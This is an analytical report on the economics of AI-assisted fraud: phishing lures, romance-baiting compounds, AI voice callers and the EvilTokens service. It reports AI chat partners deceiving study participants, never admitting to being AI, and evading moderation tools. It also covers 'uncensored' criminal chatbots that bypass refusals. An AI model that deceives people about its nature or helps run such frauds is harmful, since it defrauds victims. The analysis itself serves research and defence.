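Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could raise phishing profits up to 50 times, and Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) repeats the figure. Heiding's team assumed that a successful theft brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to money. They had no fraud data for that percentage, so they used the median from legitimate online marketing. At those values, a click is worth $3.20 on average.

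The cost of labour is the weakest part of the estimate. It includes 30 minutes of work for every expert email and 15 for every control email, as if somebody had written each one from scratch. By this method, ordinary phishing always loses money, which is hard to reconcile with how common it is. An expert on a Russian wage loses $2 an hour, while a phisher who uses AI earns $95.

But the experts wrote one email for their whole group. Dividing the half hour among 25 recipients, with everything else unchanged, gives the expert a profit of about $81 an hour. That removes most of AI's advantage, which returns only when the recipients have too little in common for one template to suit them.

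The German results give a better idea of the cost. Seven minutes at the same Russian wage comes to 64 cents, so a click from a human-written email costs about $2.60, compared with about 30 cents for an AI-tailored one. These figures exclude the cost of sending each email, which is a fraction of a cent.

For an operator who already has a working template, tailoring adds 3 cents per message and brings in roughly four to six more clicks per hundred messages, so each extra click costs between 50 and 85 cents. Tailoring is profitable if a click is worth $3.20 but loses money if it is worth 20 cents.

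For the richest targets, human writers were still worth paying for, at least compared with the small models in the experiment. Writing to 100 people by hand costs about $61 more than using AI and yields about 14 more clicks, or roughly $4.40 for each extra click. That is tiny compared with a theft like the $7.3 million taken from H2-Pharma. AI's new use is against mid-value targets, for whom a personalized message is worth a few cents but not several minutes of a writer's time.

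The software also costs money to develop. Heiding and colleagues estimate that theirs took 260 hours, or $16,120, and under their middle assumptions an attacker would need 10,213 targets to earn that back. Few operators would build such a system for one campaign, but a phishing service can spread the cost over all its customers, as developers already do by reusing kit code. EvilTokens is one service that has moved in this direction. *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that it makes heavy use of AI to personalise attacks.

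### Copied pages and invented pages

Most phishing pages copy a real site, and AI can save little on that work when a basic kit costs as little as $10. For example, BlueKit, a phishing service that appeared on a criminal forum in April 2026, offers ready-made pages for 97 brands in 176 variants, according to Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026). The sellers describe the pages as "ready to deploy in one click", so customers don't need AI to copy any of those brands.

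Ordinary automation can even make a different page for each victim. *LogoKit Phishing Kit Screenshots Victim Sites in Real Time* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how LogoKit identifies the victim's employer from the email address in the link. The kit then takes a live screenshot of the employer's website, uses it as the background for a login form and adds the matching logo. LogoKit was already fetching logos in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each page is new, so security companies have no fixed template to recognise.

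One of the Chinese-language services that Google studied uses AI to make its pages unique. LogoKit gets a similar result from a screenshot, which shows the page exactly, whereas an AI model asked to redraw a page may get details wrong. AI could still save developers time when they write or change a kit's code, but their customers would save money only if prices fell.

AI helps more with invented pages, which have no original to copy. Phishing services often need harmless-looking pages to show to security scanners. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* reports that Tycoon 2FA's operators typically use generative AI to make these decoys quickly. A visitor who fails a location check sees the decoy instead of the fake login page. Defenders would soon learn to recognise a decoy that was reused on every domain, but with AI, inventing a different company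 for each domain presumably costs very little.

The phishing service Athena StealthRoute sells AI writing as a feature. Its "AI Studio" offers six kinds of writing job, according to Maundrill's *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious Activity* (2026). Five produce lures and related material, and the sixth produces decoy pages. The platform also manages domains and links, but it relies on outside services to steal passwords and session tokens.

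Abnormal AI, the security firm that discovered Athena, found about 89,700 messages with the platform's link pattern at about 2,280 organisations over six months. This count indicates how much the platform sends, but not how many customers used the AI Studio or whether its lures worked better. The link pattern stayed the same when the wording changed. Abnormal AI suggests using shared servers, matching code and recognisable links to connect attacks whose text differs.

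Fraudsters who need a fake business should benefit too, such as the toll gangs, who charge stolen cards through sham online shops. Microsoft (2025) says scammers can use AI to generate entire fake websites, profiles and customer service chats "at minimal cost". Microsoft doesn't give a figure or compare the cost with that of a ready-made shop template.

### Does translation open up new countries?

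Criminals had free online translators long before ChatGPT. Those tools translated finished text, often stiffly. A language model can write the lure directly in Japanese, choose the right level of politeness and imitate the style of a bank's notices. It can also rewrite a passage on request or answer a victim who writes back.

Claims that AI translation makes phishing more successful still rest mostly on opinion. Heiding and Lermen argue that AI removes the language barriers that used to limit international fraud, but they tested only English. Microsoft says AI helps attackers adapt messages to local audiences, but it did not measure the effect.

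The German experiment comes closest to a test. Its generic AI email, in both English and German, drew about as many clicks as the human-written one. However, the researchers picked the most suitable of three candidates written by GPT-4o. An operator who can't read German couldn't judge them, although a second AI model might help. The result also doesn't show that older translation software would have done worse.

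Translation was never a large expense for a mass mailing. If a translator charges $20 for a short text sent to 100,000 people, the cost is 0.02 cents per message. The security firm Barracuda found emails from LogoKit campaigns in English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. They covered routine matters such as expiring passwords and failed deliveries, which need only a few stock sentences. Mascellino's report does not attribute the emails to AI. Better translation should help more where every message is different, as in tailored lures and conversations.

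If AI had helped phishers target new countries, phishing in languages such as Japanese should have grown faster than phishing in English since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Testing that would require counts of messages by language from before and after. Microsoft's published country figures aren't enough because they cover every kind of cyber threat, don't identify the language of messages and depend partly on where Microsoft has customers. They show that 24.8% of its affected customers in the first half of 2025 were in the United States, 3.3% in Germany and 2.6% in Japan. Even a rise in Japanese phishing wouldn't by itself show that AI was the cause, since a new kit for Japanese banks could produce one without AI.

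Criminals also need several things that translation doesn't supply, including a suitable phishing kit. Victims expect the page of their own bank or delivery company, so developers made kits specifically for Dutch banks. The toll gangs needed racks of handsets and accounts to send texts to local phones. Payment fraud requires a bank account that won't alarm the victim. The thieves who robbed H2-Pharma had an American account ready, although the supplier they imitated was German.

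Cash-out can be the hardest part to move to a new country, since the toll gangs' method fails at banks that require a login to their own app. In the invented campaign from the profit equation, the average message brought in 5 cents and cost 2 cents to send and follow up. Suppose the operator translates the lure perfectly and for free, and just as many people in the new country fall for it. If the operator can cash out only 5% of the thefts there instead of 25%, the average message brings in 1 cent and still costs 2. The operator would need to cash out 10% to cover the cost of the messages, before paying for a kit with the right local banks.

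## Can AI replace the people who talk to victims?

An operator pays for a lure once and can send it to 100,000 people, but has to pay for a separate conversation with each person who replies. Some frauds consist almost entirely of conversation. In romance fraud, the criminal pretends to love the victim and then asks for money. In investment fraud, the victim pays into a fake trading site, often after weeks of friendly messages. Business email compromise can also take several exchanges, as the theft from H2-Pharma did.

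In the profit equation, the cost of this labour is R × h, the number of replies times the cost of handling each one. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, as with mass email. Attacks that take effort for each target don't scale. One of Herley's examples is the "Nigerian" scam, which promises the victim a share of a fortune in return for fees paid in advance. It starts as a cheap mass mailing but needs slow, manual persuasion once somebody answers. If AI could do the persuading, the whole fraud would scale.

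### Why an implausible email can make more money

Nigerian scam emails are famously hard to believe. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that this helps the scammers. In one online collection, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. A more believable story would bring more replies, but many would come from people who later see through the fraud or refuse to pay, after the fraudster has spent hours on them. An absurd story deters these people from replying.

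The calculation behind this is short. Let p be the chance that a person who replies eventually pays, v the taking if they do, and h the labour cost of the conversation. The operator gains v − h from someone who pays and loses h on someone who doesn't, so the expected profit from a reply is

p × (v − h) − (1 − p) × h = p × v − h

A reply is worth pursuing only if the chance that the person pays (p) times the amount they would pay (v) is more than the labour cost of talking to them (h). If a successful scam brings in $2,000 and the labour costs $100, the operator breaks even on people with a 5% chance of paying and loses money on anyone less likely to pay. If AI cuts the labour cost to $5, the break-even chance falls to 0.25%, or 1 in 400.

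The labour cost also determines which lure is more profitable. Suppose an absurd email brings 100 replies and 10 payments, while a believable one brings 1,000 replies and 20 payments. These numbers are invented, and each payment is again $2,000.

| Labour cost per reply | Profit from the absurd email | Profit from the believable email |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10,000 | −$60,000 |
| $5 | $19,500 | $35,000 |

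The believable email brings in 900 more replies and 10 more payments, so each extra reply is worth about $22. The believable email becomes the better choice once a conversation costs less than that.

Herley based his model on the assumption that the people who still answer an absurd email are the most gullible, but he didn't measure who replied to what. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* cites earlier research in which the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners, such as professors, doctors and bankers. That doesn't refute the model, because a professor can be gullible about this kind of story. But senders may mention Nigeria simply because they copy old templates.

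Herley also showed that operators do badly when good targets are rare. In one example, a success earns nine times what a failure costs. When the share of people who would pay falls from 10% to 1%, the number of victims falls by a factor of 24, because the operator also has to be choosier. Defenders can exploit this by adding fake victims. Lacsina, in *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time*, reports that bots have held 2.5 million fake conversations with scammers. The conversations average less than four minutes each, or about 33 cents of labour at the Russian wage used earlier. The tactic will cost scammers even less if they are also using bots.

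If AI makes conversation cheaper, operators are likely to make their lures more believable, pursue more of the people who reply, and go after smaller sums. At a 5% chance of payment, a conversation that costs $100 breaks even if the payment is $2,000, while one that costs $5 breaks even at $100.

All of this assumes that p stays the same, but people will probably become warier if thousands of operators start more conversations. If a successful fraud brings in $2,000 and each conversation costs $5, a fall in p from 1% to 0.2% turns a profit of $15 per reply into a loss of $1.

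### Who does the talking in scam compounds?

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders and five victims of romance-baiting, which combines romance and investment fraud. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. Crime syndicates run these frauds from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they hold many workers by force and threaten or beat those who miss their quotas.

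The fraud has three stages. In the first, which the researchers call the Hook, workers contact strangers in bulk, for instance with a text that seems to have gone to the wrong number. In the second, the Line, they build trust over weeks or months. In the third, the Sinker, a senior specialist takes over and persuades the victim to put more and more money into a fake investment site.

The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where 87% of staff worked on the first two stages. The paper's summary applies that figure to scam labour in general, though other divisions may differ. The figure is also a share of headcount, and workers held by force presumably account for a much smaller share of what the division spends on staff.

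Most of the work is scripted text chat. One trafficking survivor described copying and pasting ready-made dialogue. Workers ask early on about a person's job, family, daily schedule and investment experience, and the team then decides whether to continue. This follows Herley's rule, except that the workers filter people with questions instead of an absurd lure.

The compounds can afford a believable opening because they steal a lot from each victim, often tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. If weeks of chat with one target cost $300 and each victim loses $50,000, a compound breaks even when 0.6% of targets pay. Believable openings alone therefore don't show that AI has made conversation cheaper.

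The interviews included questions about AI from late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish and translate their messages and to draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described trials of further automation, such as one worker using AI to chat with several victims at once. None reported AI running the whole trust-building stage.

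Insiders said the main reason was cost, as trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying AI companies for each use. The paper gives no prices for either, and AI has become cheaper since, but the claim still makes economic sense. AI saves less where labour is cheaper, and a compound that already holds hundreds of workers saves little by leaving them idle. It gains more by having each worker handle more victims. If AI doubles the number of conversations each worker handles, it halves the labour cost per conversation without replacing anyone.

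That still seemed to be the pattern in August 2026, when Eric Huber, a fraud investigator at TD Bank, showed some of the compounds' software at a security conference. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) compares it to a sales team's system, with daily contact targets, a record of each victim's progress and suggested replies. Huber said the tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate it.

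Gressel and colleagues expect syndicates to automate more as governments shut compounds down, even if AI is no cheaper than the workers. A compound needs buildings, guards and protection from local officials, and a raid can close it, while software can run from anywhere.

### Do people trust an AI partner?

The same researchers tested whether AI could build trust without a human operator. Participants chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, at least 15 minutes a day with each, without knowing that one was software. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. The software used two commercial AI models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and imitated human habits such as slow replies and typos. Both partners followed a similar plan, based on real scam playbooks but without romance. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

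Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished. They trusted the AI more overall, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). The AI did best on emotional trust and felt connection. Its lead on reliability was small enough to be due to chance. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener".

The AI persuaded ten participants (46%) to install its app, while the human partners persuaded four (18%). Chance would produce a gap of this size between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on how many people installed both apps. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle game, so some participants may simply have found the AI's app more useful.

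Real scammers might have done better than the university staff in the trial, since they have months of practice and face punishment if they fail. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The trial can't show how well AI keeps a stranger's attention, because the people in it had agreed to chat every day. Ten of the 32 participants dropped out for lack of time or interest, and in a real fraud each dropout would have been a failed attempt.

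When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly guessed which. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. It could also mean that anyone who looked for clues would have found them, in which case AI will lose some of its advantage as people learn to expect it. However, both models are far behind the best models of late 2026, which probably give fewer clues.

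Asking the AI directly would not have helped. When the researchers gave models from three companies the same role and asked each one five versions of "are you an AI?", 20 times per version, none ever admitted it.

The team also generated 250 romance-baiting conversations and ran them through three companies' automatic moderation tools, which correctly identified none. One of the tools, Meta's Llama Guard 3, did flag 97.6% of the conversations from a tax scam, which contained threats and urgent demands, but the early stages of romance-baiting look like ordinary friendship. If a person takes over before anyone mentions money, the company that supplies the AI may never see anything suspicious.

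### AI on the phone

AI voices have come closer to replacing people in phone fraud (voice phishing). In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) played recordings of scam calls to 4,100 American adults or showed them transcripts, and interviewed another 12 people in depth. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5% of survey participants complied. For calls from a supposed relative in distress, up to 36% said they would or might do as the caller asked. The best AI voices were about as persuasive as human ones.

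People may act differently on a real call than in a survey, so 16.5% is not a forecast of how many would lose money. The cost comparison is more informative, because Heiding and colleagues calculated that scam calls by people earning American wages lose money, while AI calls could be profitable with several of the voice models. They think the main danger is that automation is cheap, not that AI is superhumanly persuasive.

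*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo and colleagues, 2024) tested an automated caller and estimated that each call would cost an attacker about 39 cents, 72% of it for generating the voice. At that rate, a single $2,000 payment from a victim would cover the cost of about 5,000 calls.

Thirty-nine cents buys 41 seconds of work at the average American wage, but more than four minutes at the average Russian wage. So at 2024 prices, AI was far cheaper than an American caller but perhaps no cheaper than a badly paid one. This fits what the compound insiders said about trafficked labour.

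Criminals can now buy AI agents that talk to victims by phone. Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026) describes ATHR, a platform that costs $4,000 plus 10% of the buyer's profits. It sends a fake security alert with a phone number but no link. When the victim calls, an AI agent follows a ten-part script about suspicious activity on the account, which ends with a request for a six-digit verification code. Fake sign-in pages for eight brands collect passwords during the call.

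The need for this kind of labour limits the toll-text gangs, who must have somebody available whenever a one-time code arrives. An AI agent can wait around the clock and take many calls at once. Human callers often work for a share of the takings, which ATHR's developer now collects instead. But the platform can also send calls to a human operator, so its developer evidently expects some customers to want one. Abnormal AI saw a dashboard with 243 interactions, but that figure doesn't show how many calls the AI handled or how many people it deceived.

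Balonx, which targets bank customers in Mexico, also keeps people involved. According to KnowBe4's *New Phishing Kit Uses AI to Fully Automate Vishing Attacks*, human operators can watch the calls live and step in if the AI runs into trouble. If one person supervises ten calls at once, the labour cost per call is a tenth of what it would be if a person made each call, so fraudsters can save most of that cost without trusting the AI completely.

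Microsoft found that malicious calls through Teams, its workplace chat and calling software, rose to nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June 2026. It doesn't say how many of the calls used AI. Nearly all came on weekdays, which Microsoft attributes to attackers calling when their targets are at work, though it could also mean that human callers work office hours. A growing share of the calls went unanswered or ended quickly, so the number of victims has probably not risen tenfold.

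### Business email compromise starts with small talk

The first message in business email compromise rarely needs good writing. According to Microsoft, between 87% and 92% of first messages in the second quarter of 2026 were generic openers such as "Are you at your desk?", and only 3% to 8% asked for a payment or a document straight away. AI can't save much work on messages this short. The harder work comes after someone replies, when the criminal has to sound like a particular colleague and answer questions.

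A generic opener also does little filtering, because almost anyone might answer it, including people who would never change a payment without checking. By Herley's logic, operators who use it must either spend little on each conversation or take large sums from their victims. Business payments can be very large, so generic openers don't prove that AI is conducting the conversations. Microsoft's figures also cover only three months, too short a period to show whether openers have changed since chatbots appeared.

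The campaign of 1 June 2026, which reached more than 67,000 people in under three hours, was an exception because it opened with a request. Some messages appeared to come from a sales executive and asked for a list of customers with unpaid invoices. Others appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for the executive's salary to be sent to a new bank account. The messages contained no link or attachment, so the fraud depended on replies.

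Microsoft judged that this campaign was too large to run by hand, but the methods used don't require a language model, and Microsoft doesn't mention one. The sender used a script and a commercial bulk-email service to send roughly 400 messages a minute. The script filled in details such as the executive's name, as a mail merge does. Many messages went to shared addresses such as "payroll", so the sender didn't need to find out who worked there.

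The sender also seems to have planned for limited labour. Each email contained an invisible image that reported when somebody opened the email, so the sender could see whom to follow up first. The direct request may also have saved labour, since a person who answers it is already considering doing what it asks. If 1% of recipients replied, that would be about 670 conversations. AI could save far more labour on those than on the original emails, and a criminal who has broken into a mailbox can also use it to prepare, as with EvilTokens' analysis of stolen inboxes. The fraud would still have to get past any payment checks at the company.

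### Are fraudsters chasing smaller sums?

Some evidence, including the chat trials in the compounds and the AI callers, suggests that AI lets each fraudster pursue more people. There is less support for the prediction that fraudsters will chase smaller sums. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied cybercrime forums using a collection of more than 100 million posts. Some forum members run romance scams or sell sexual chats under a false identity, and both activities are obvious candidates for automation.

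Several of them were disappointed with AI. One wrote that a complicated question easily exposes an AI chat partner. Others thought the flood of automated messages had made people suspicious, and that some potential victims now preferred to talk to a chatbot they had chosen themselves. In Herley's rule, this means that h had fallen, but p had fallen too.

Some members responded by moving upmarket. One advised a seller who worked with a real woman to advertise this and raise her prices. Hughes and colleagues found discussions of a shift towards fewer interactions, handled by people, that earn more per victim, with AI supplying some of the images and voices. This strategy, the opposite of chasing smaller sums, makes sense if cheap conversation has become so common that victims will pay extra for a human one.

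Organised groups such as the compounds' owners have little reason to post on these open forums. Members who complain may also be less skilled than those who quietly make money. A better test would compare how much individual victims lost before and after AI chat became common, separately for each kind of fraud.

### The jobs that still need people

People still run the Sinker stage. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior specialists take over once a victim trusts the persona, because a mistake then could waste weeks of work. The specialist has to notice the victim's doubts and answer them at once. The operation must also make the fake investment site show convincing gains, let some victims withdraw a little money to reassure them, and invent fees when they ask for the rest.

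The economics favour people over AI at this stage because losing a victim is expensive. Suppose a specialist costs $500 per victim and the victim has $50,000 to lose. If AI is one percentage point less likely to get the money, the syndicate loses as much on average as it saves by replacing the specialist. AI makes more financial sense at the Hook stage, where most strangers will never pay anything and a clumsy reply usually loses nothing.

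People also have to do the work outside the conversation, such as recruiting bank account holders, laundering the money and dealing with local officials. Video calls are partly automated. Workers use face-swapping software for short ones and sometimes bring in a stand-in.

These jobs could become the new limit on the business. In the Myanmar division, about 260 people worked on the first two stages and about 40 did everything else. If AI brought ten times as many victims to the final stage, those 40 could not handle them all. The syndicate would have to train more specialists, let AI handle the conversations about money, or keep only the richest victims.

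## What do criminals actually use AI for?

Hughes and colleagues found in a 2026 study that most people on open cybercrime forums who try AI get little from it beyond help with ordinary coding and writing. Their study is the best evidence that AI has changed the trade only slightly. The best evidence of a larger change is EvilTokens, a device code phishing service that used AI to search stolen email for money. About 1,000 criminals had used the service before Microsoft and its partners shut it down in September 2026.

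### What forum members do with AI

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures and compare the evidence with both. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", a criminal working alone can buy software that runs most of a fraud. In "Vibercrime", named after "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary words and letting AI write it), criminals use AI for coding and routine tasks, but the trade is organised and makes money much as before.

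The researchers searched a large archive of forum posts for words related to AI. They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025, and read 3,203 of them closely. They chose 600 of these at random and used an AI model to pick the other 2,603, which seemed to be about AI-assisted coding.

The AI-picked threads were longer and more detailed, but relying on them alone would have made AI coding look far more common than it was. The model also labeled threads in which AI had helped someone past a barrier, but those labels were almost always wrong. The study is therefore a good guide to how forum members use AI, but it can't be used to estimate how many of them do.

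The threads contain little sign that AI turns beginners into capable criminals. Members who could already program found that it saved them time, mostly in their day jobs and hobby projects. When the AI's code failed, members who couldn't program didn't know which part was broken or how to ask for a fix. Most people still used ready-made scripts for tasks specific to crime.

This may be because a beginner can buy a working phishing page for $10, so a lack of coding skill isn't what keeps them out of the trade. AI may still be better suited to phishing code than to other software. One member warned that relying on AI quickly erodes a programmer's skills, but thought it could be good enough for scams and phishing, where the quality of the code matters less. Defenders often take phishing pages offline quickly, so the code doesn't need to be easy to maintain.

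AI was most useful in schemes that already depended on volume. Members used it to fill websites with search-engine bait, write e-books and run social media bots. Each item earns very little, so a lower cost per item matters. People still did a lot of pasting and editing, and many of these schemes brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Website owners also complained that their income was falling because people now got answers from chatbots or Google's AI summaries, and some responded by producing even more pages.

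Several romance scammers were disappointed with AI chat partners, but one member wrote in early 2025 that replying with cloned voice messages made people more trusting. Others doubted that newcomers could make money this way. In late 2023, a member guessed that if 5,000 people copied a scheme based on an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read a further sample of 575. By then AI coding had become normal, especially with Anthropic's Claude, but members still used it mainly for generic programming. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others announced projects they had finished with AI, then found no way to make money from them.

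Members also reported falling prices for software work, and some supplemented their fraud income with low-paid manual jobs. The researchers call AI's help with coding "a new baseline rather than a gold rush". Herley and Florêncio's model of phishing predicts a similar result when tools become cheaper, because newcomers compete away the gains.

### Would a successful criminal post about it?

Forum members themselves suspect that successful criminals keep quiet. One wrote that the successful minority would never want to attract attention to their work.

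Hughes and colleagues found almost no trade in AI that automates the day-to-day running of a criminal business. When earlier techniques worked, forum members usually started trading in them, because a working method brings its owner status and can be sold as a guide or a tool. The researchers accept that some people may still have found good uses for AI without mentioning them.

This argument is reasonable, but the study also contains a counterexample. Discussion of writing articles with AI peaked early and then steadily declined. Hughes and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped asking questions because they had found methods that worked. If so, a lack of discussion about other uses is only weak evidence that those uses failed.

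Some of the trade may also have moved to apps such as Telegram, as the researchers acknowledge, and the study doesn't cover invitation-only groups. They found no adverts for tools that made meaningful use of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but EvilTokens was such a tool, and its operators sold it through Telegram. EvilTokens came to light in 2026, as did BlueKit and Athena StealthRoute, which also offer AI features, so that finding may have been accurate for 2025 and since gone out of date.

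### How EvilTokens used AI

The cybercrime service EvilTokens launched in February 2026, and Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations (Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft and partners disrupt EvilTokens, a comprehensive cybercrime service for financial fraud*). It gave customers dozens of ready-made templates and an AI assistant that helped them write emails for particular targets. The emails used 44 themes, such as invoices and shared files (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*).

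The most unusual use of AI in EvilTokens came after criminals had broken into an email account. The software could summarise and translate the victim's email, find discussions of bank transfers and unpaid invoices, and work out who controlled payments and whom those people trusted. It then suggested whom to impersonate and drafted the message. Microsoft says criminals used to need days or weeks to search an inbox for such opportunities, and that EvilTokens largely automated the search and finished it within minutes.

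None of this required the best AI available. The security research group Cisco Talos, drawing on earlier research by the firm Sekoia, describes a system that used Meta's Llama models to score mailboxes by how much money they might yield, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, to translate the email. The system produced three tailored plans for business email compromise for each mailbox. Devendorf (2026) also found in *EvilTokens* that the service used Llama to summarise stolen messages.

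This lowers a cost that ordinary phishing kits don't affect. The criminals who robbed H2-Pharma had to find the executive's question to his supplier among his other emails and work out how to exploit it. If a person needs three eight-hour days to go through one inbox, the labour costs about $130 at the Russian wage used earlier. Few criminals would spend that on a small company that might have nothing worth stealing. They can check every account they break into if software reads each inbox for almost nothing.

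The saving may be smaller than Microsoft's comparison implies, because a criminal can search a mailbox for "invoice" without AI. But other developers evidently see value in the same idea. The security firm Eye Security examined two phishing kits and found that one used AI to map a company's payments, invoices and outstanding balances. The firm says a single operator can now attack dozens of victims from one dashboard.

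AI probably played a smaller part in the 12,000 break-ins. Microsoft attributes the wider campaign's high success rate to automation and to generating codes on demand, so that the normal 15-minute limit was not an obstacle. Ordinary software can do both. AI-written lures may also have helped, but Microsoft does not compare the attack with the same one using fixed templates.

Varied wording isn't reliable evidence of AI either. According to Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), the security firm Huntress found no two identical lures across hundreds of incidents, which suggested that criminals were using AI to personalise them. Cisco Talos recovered two emails sent about four minutes apart through ARToken, a service closely related to EvilTokens. The emails were nearly identical but contained different short random strings. Under a strict comparison, they would count as different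 lures, although a simple script could have produced both.

Those two emails relied on a real business relationship. They appeared to come from the accounts department of a Wisconsin contractor and asked one of its customers about unpaid invoices. A criminal with access to a stolen inbox can find many such relationships, and EvilTokens' AI was designed to extract this information.

### What the growth figures count

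CyberScoop and Paubox, an email security vendor, interpret an often-repeated figure of 1,380% differently. CyberScoop presents it as the growth in EvilTokens' own attacks between early 2025 and early 2026. That can't be right if the service launched in February 2026, because there would have been no earlier attacks to compare. Paubox describes it as the growth in device code phishing in general, which is more plausible and would mean there were nearly 15 attacks in early 2026 for every one a year before.

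Okta notes that the security firm Push Security reported a similar rise, but measured it from the start of 2026. Large multiples are easy to reach when the starting number is small, and Microsoft describes earlier device code attacks as typically narrow in scope. Some of the new attacks may also have replaced other phishing, since Okta and another security firm, Proofpoint, saw indications that some criminals had switched from relay phishing to device codes.

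Barracuda's *The EvilTokens phishing kit is driving the surge* (2026) reports more than 7 million device code attacks in four weeks of spring 2026. This figure counts attacks the company detected, so it doesn't show how many people entered a code. It is almost 600 times the number of inboxes that Microsoft linked to EvilTokens over the service's whole life. None of these figures separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

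### What customers paid, and what they got

Reports of EvilTokens' price differ widely. Kapko, Greig and Cisco Talos all give a $1,500 joining fee and a recurring $500 subscription, which Talos says is charged monthly. But *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Charlotte Surrey, a Coinbase investigator, put the price at $100 to $300 a month. These figures can't describe the same subscription.

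The payments fit the higher price better. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, traced about $1.1 million to EvilTokens in more than 1,000 deposits from over 700 addresses, or roughly $1,100 per deposit. A thousand payments of $300 would have brought in only $300,000. For example, 600 joining fees and 400 monthly payments would total $1.1 million.

The lower price may be for an earlier version or for one part of the product. Roberts dates the payments from October 2025, four months before the launch date Microsoft gives, so some of the money may have been for something else. Cisco Talos reports that EvilTokens also sold some tools separately, including pages for keeping out security scanners and a $500 program for browsing victims' accounts.

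If the split between joining fees and monthly payments is roughly right, many customers paid for little beyond joining. Some may have given up, and others may have joined shortly before Coinbase's count ends in June 2026. The number of addresses may also differ from the number of customers, since one person can pay from several addresses and several people can share an account.

At the higher price, a complete EvilTokens subscription was expensive for a phishing service. The monthly fee was about 40% higher than RaccoonO365's $355, and the joining fee was more than four times that amount. Greig reports that investigators found EvilTokens was largely "vibe coded", so AI probably made it cheaper to develop. The developers apparently didn't pass this saving on to customers. They charged more for a service that automated more of the work, and their traced income was about eleven times the $100,000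 that Microsoft traced to RaccoonO365.

EvilTokens removed much of the need for technical skill in phishing, but its $1,500 price is still a barrier to someone who could buy a basic kit for $10. Surrey's statement to Roberts that it "completely obliterates the barrier to entry" is therefore too strong.

Twelve thousand inboxes among 1,000 users is an average of 12 each. The traced payments come to about $92 per inbox, compared with roughly $20 per known stolen login at RaccoonO365. These averages are rough because investigators can miss both payments and victims. Still, a customer would have needed a profitable use for the accounts.

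Microsoft connected EvilTokens with 13 complaints to the FBI in which victims reported losses of about $1.7 million, or roughly $130,000 each. Microsoft considers this total conservative because many victims don't report fraud. Nine thefts of that average size would bring in more than all the payments Coinbase traced. A few customers could therefore have made large profits while most lost their fees, which is the usual pattern in business email compromise.

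EvilTokens comes close to the "gang in a box" that Hughes and colleagues imagined. One subscription covered creating the lure, breaking in, reading the inbox and drafting the fraudulent message. Customers still needed an account that could receive a large payment and a way to move the money on before a bank stopped it. A single service with about 1,000 users also falls well short of the industry-wide change in their Stand-Alone Complex scenario.

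### The September arrests

On 15 September 2026, Microsoft and its partners used a US court order to seize 50 websites and disable more than 175 supporting domains. London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men, aged 32 and 38, on suspicion of money laundering and of making articles for use in fraud. Kapko dates the arrests to 18 September and Greig's account agrees, but Roberts gives 11 September. Police released both men on bail while the investigation continued. In its court filings, Microsoft alleges that five more unidentified people were support staff and users.

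These reports all appeared on 22 September, a week after the seizures, which was too early to tell whether the business would return. Some of what it would need was still available. Most of the service's customers had not been arrested, and Microsoft believed that other people had helped to run it. ARToken shared infrastructure and much of its technical design with EvilTokens. According to Coinbase, the operators had also been developing tools to expand beyond Microsoft accounts to Gmail and Okta.

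### Criminal chatbots and uncensored models

Some sellers offer criminals an AI chatbot instead of a finished phishing service. WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, is the best-known example. The sellers promise that these chatbots will answer requests that ordinary chatbots refuse.

Most criminal AI services add little to the AI they are built on. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Lin and other colleagues studied 212 of these services in 2023 and identified only eight underlying models. Many sellers were evidently putting their own names on the same few models. The services could write phishing emails and build phishing websites, but that doesn't mean customers made money with them.

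Forum members seemed unimpressed by such chatbots. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access but no significant evidence that anyone had used one successfully. People who said they had developed one of the best-known products called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and complained that the press exaggerated its powers. Interest in these products has declined since early 2024. By 2026, the researchers saw more sellers defrauding other criminals with offers of fake access to Claude.

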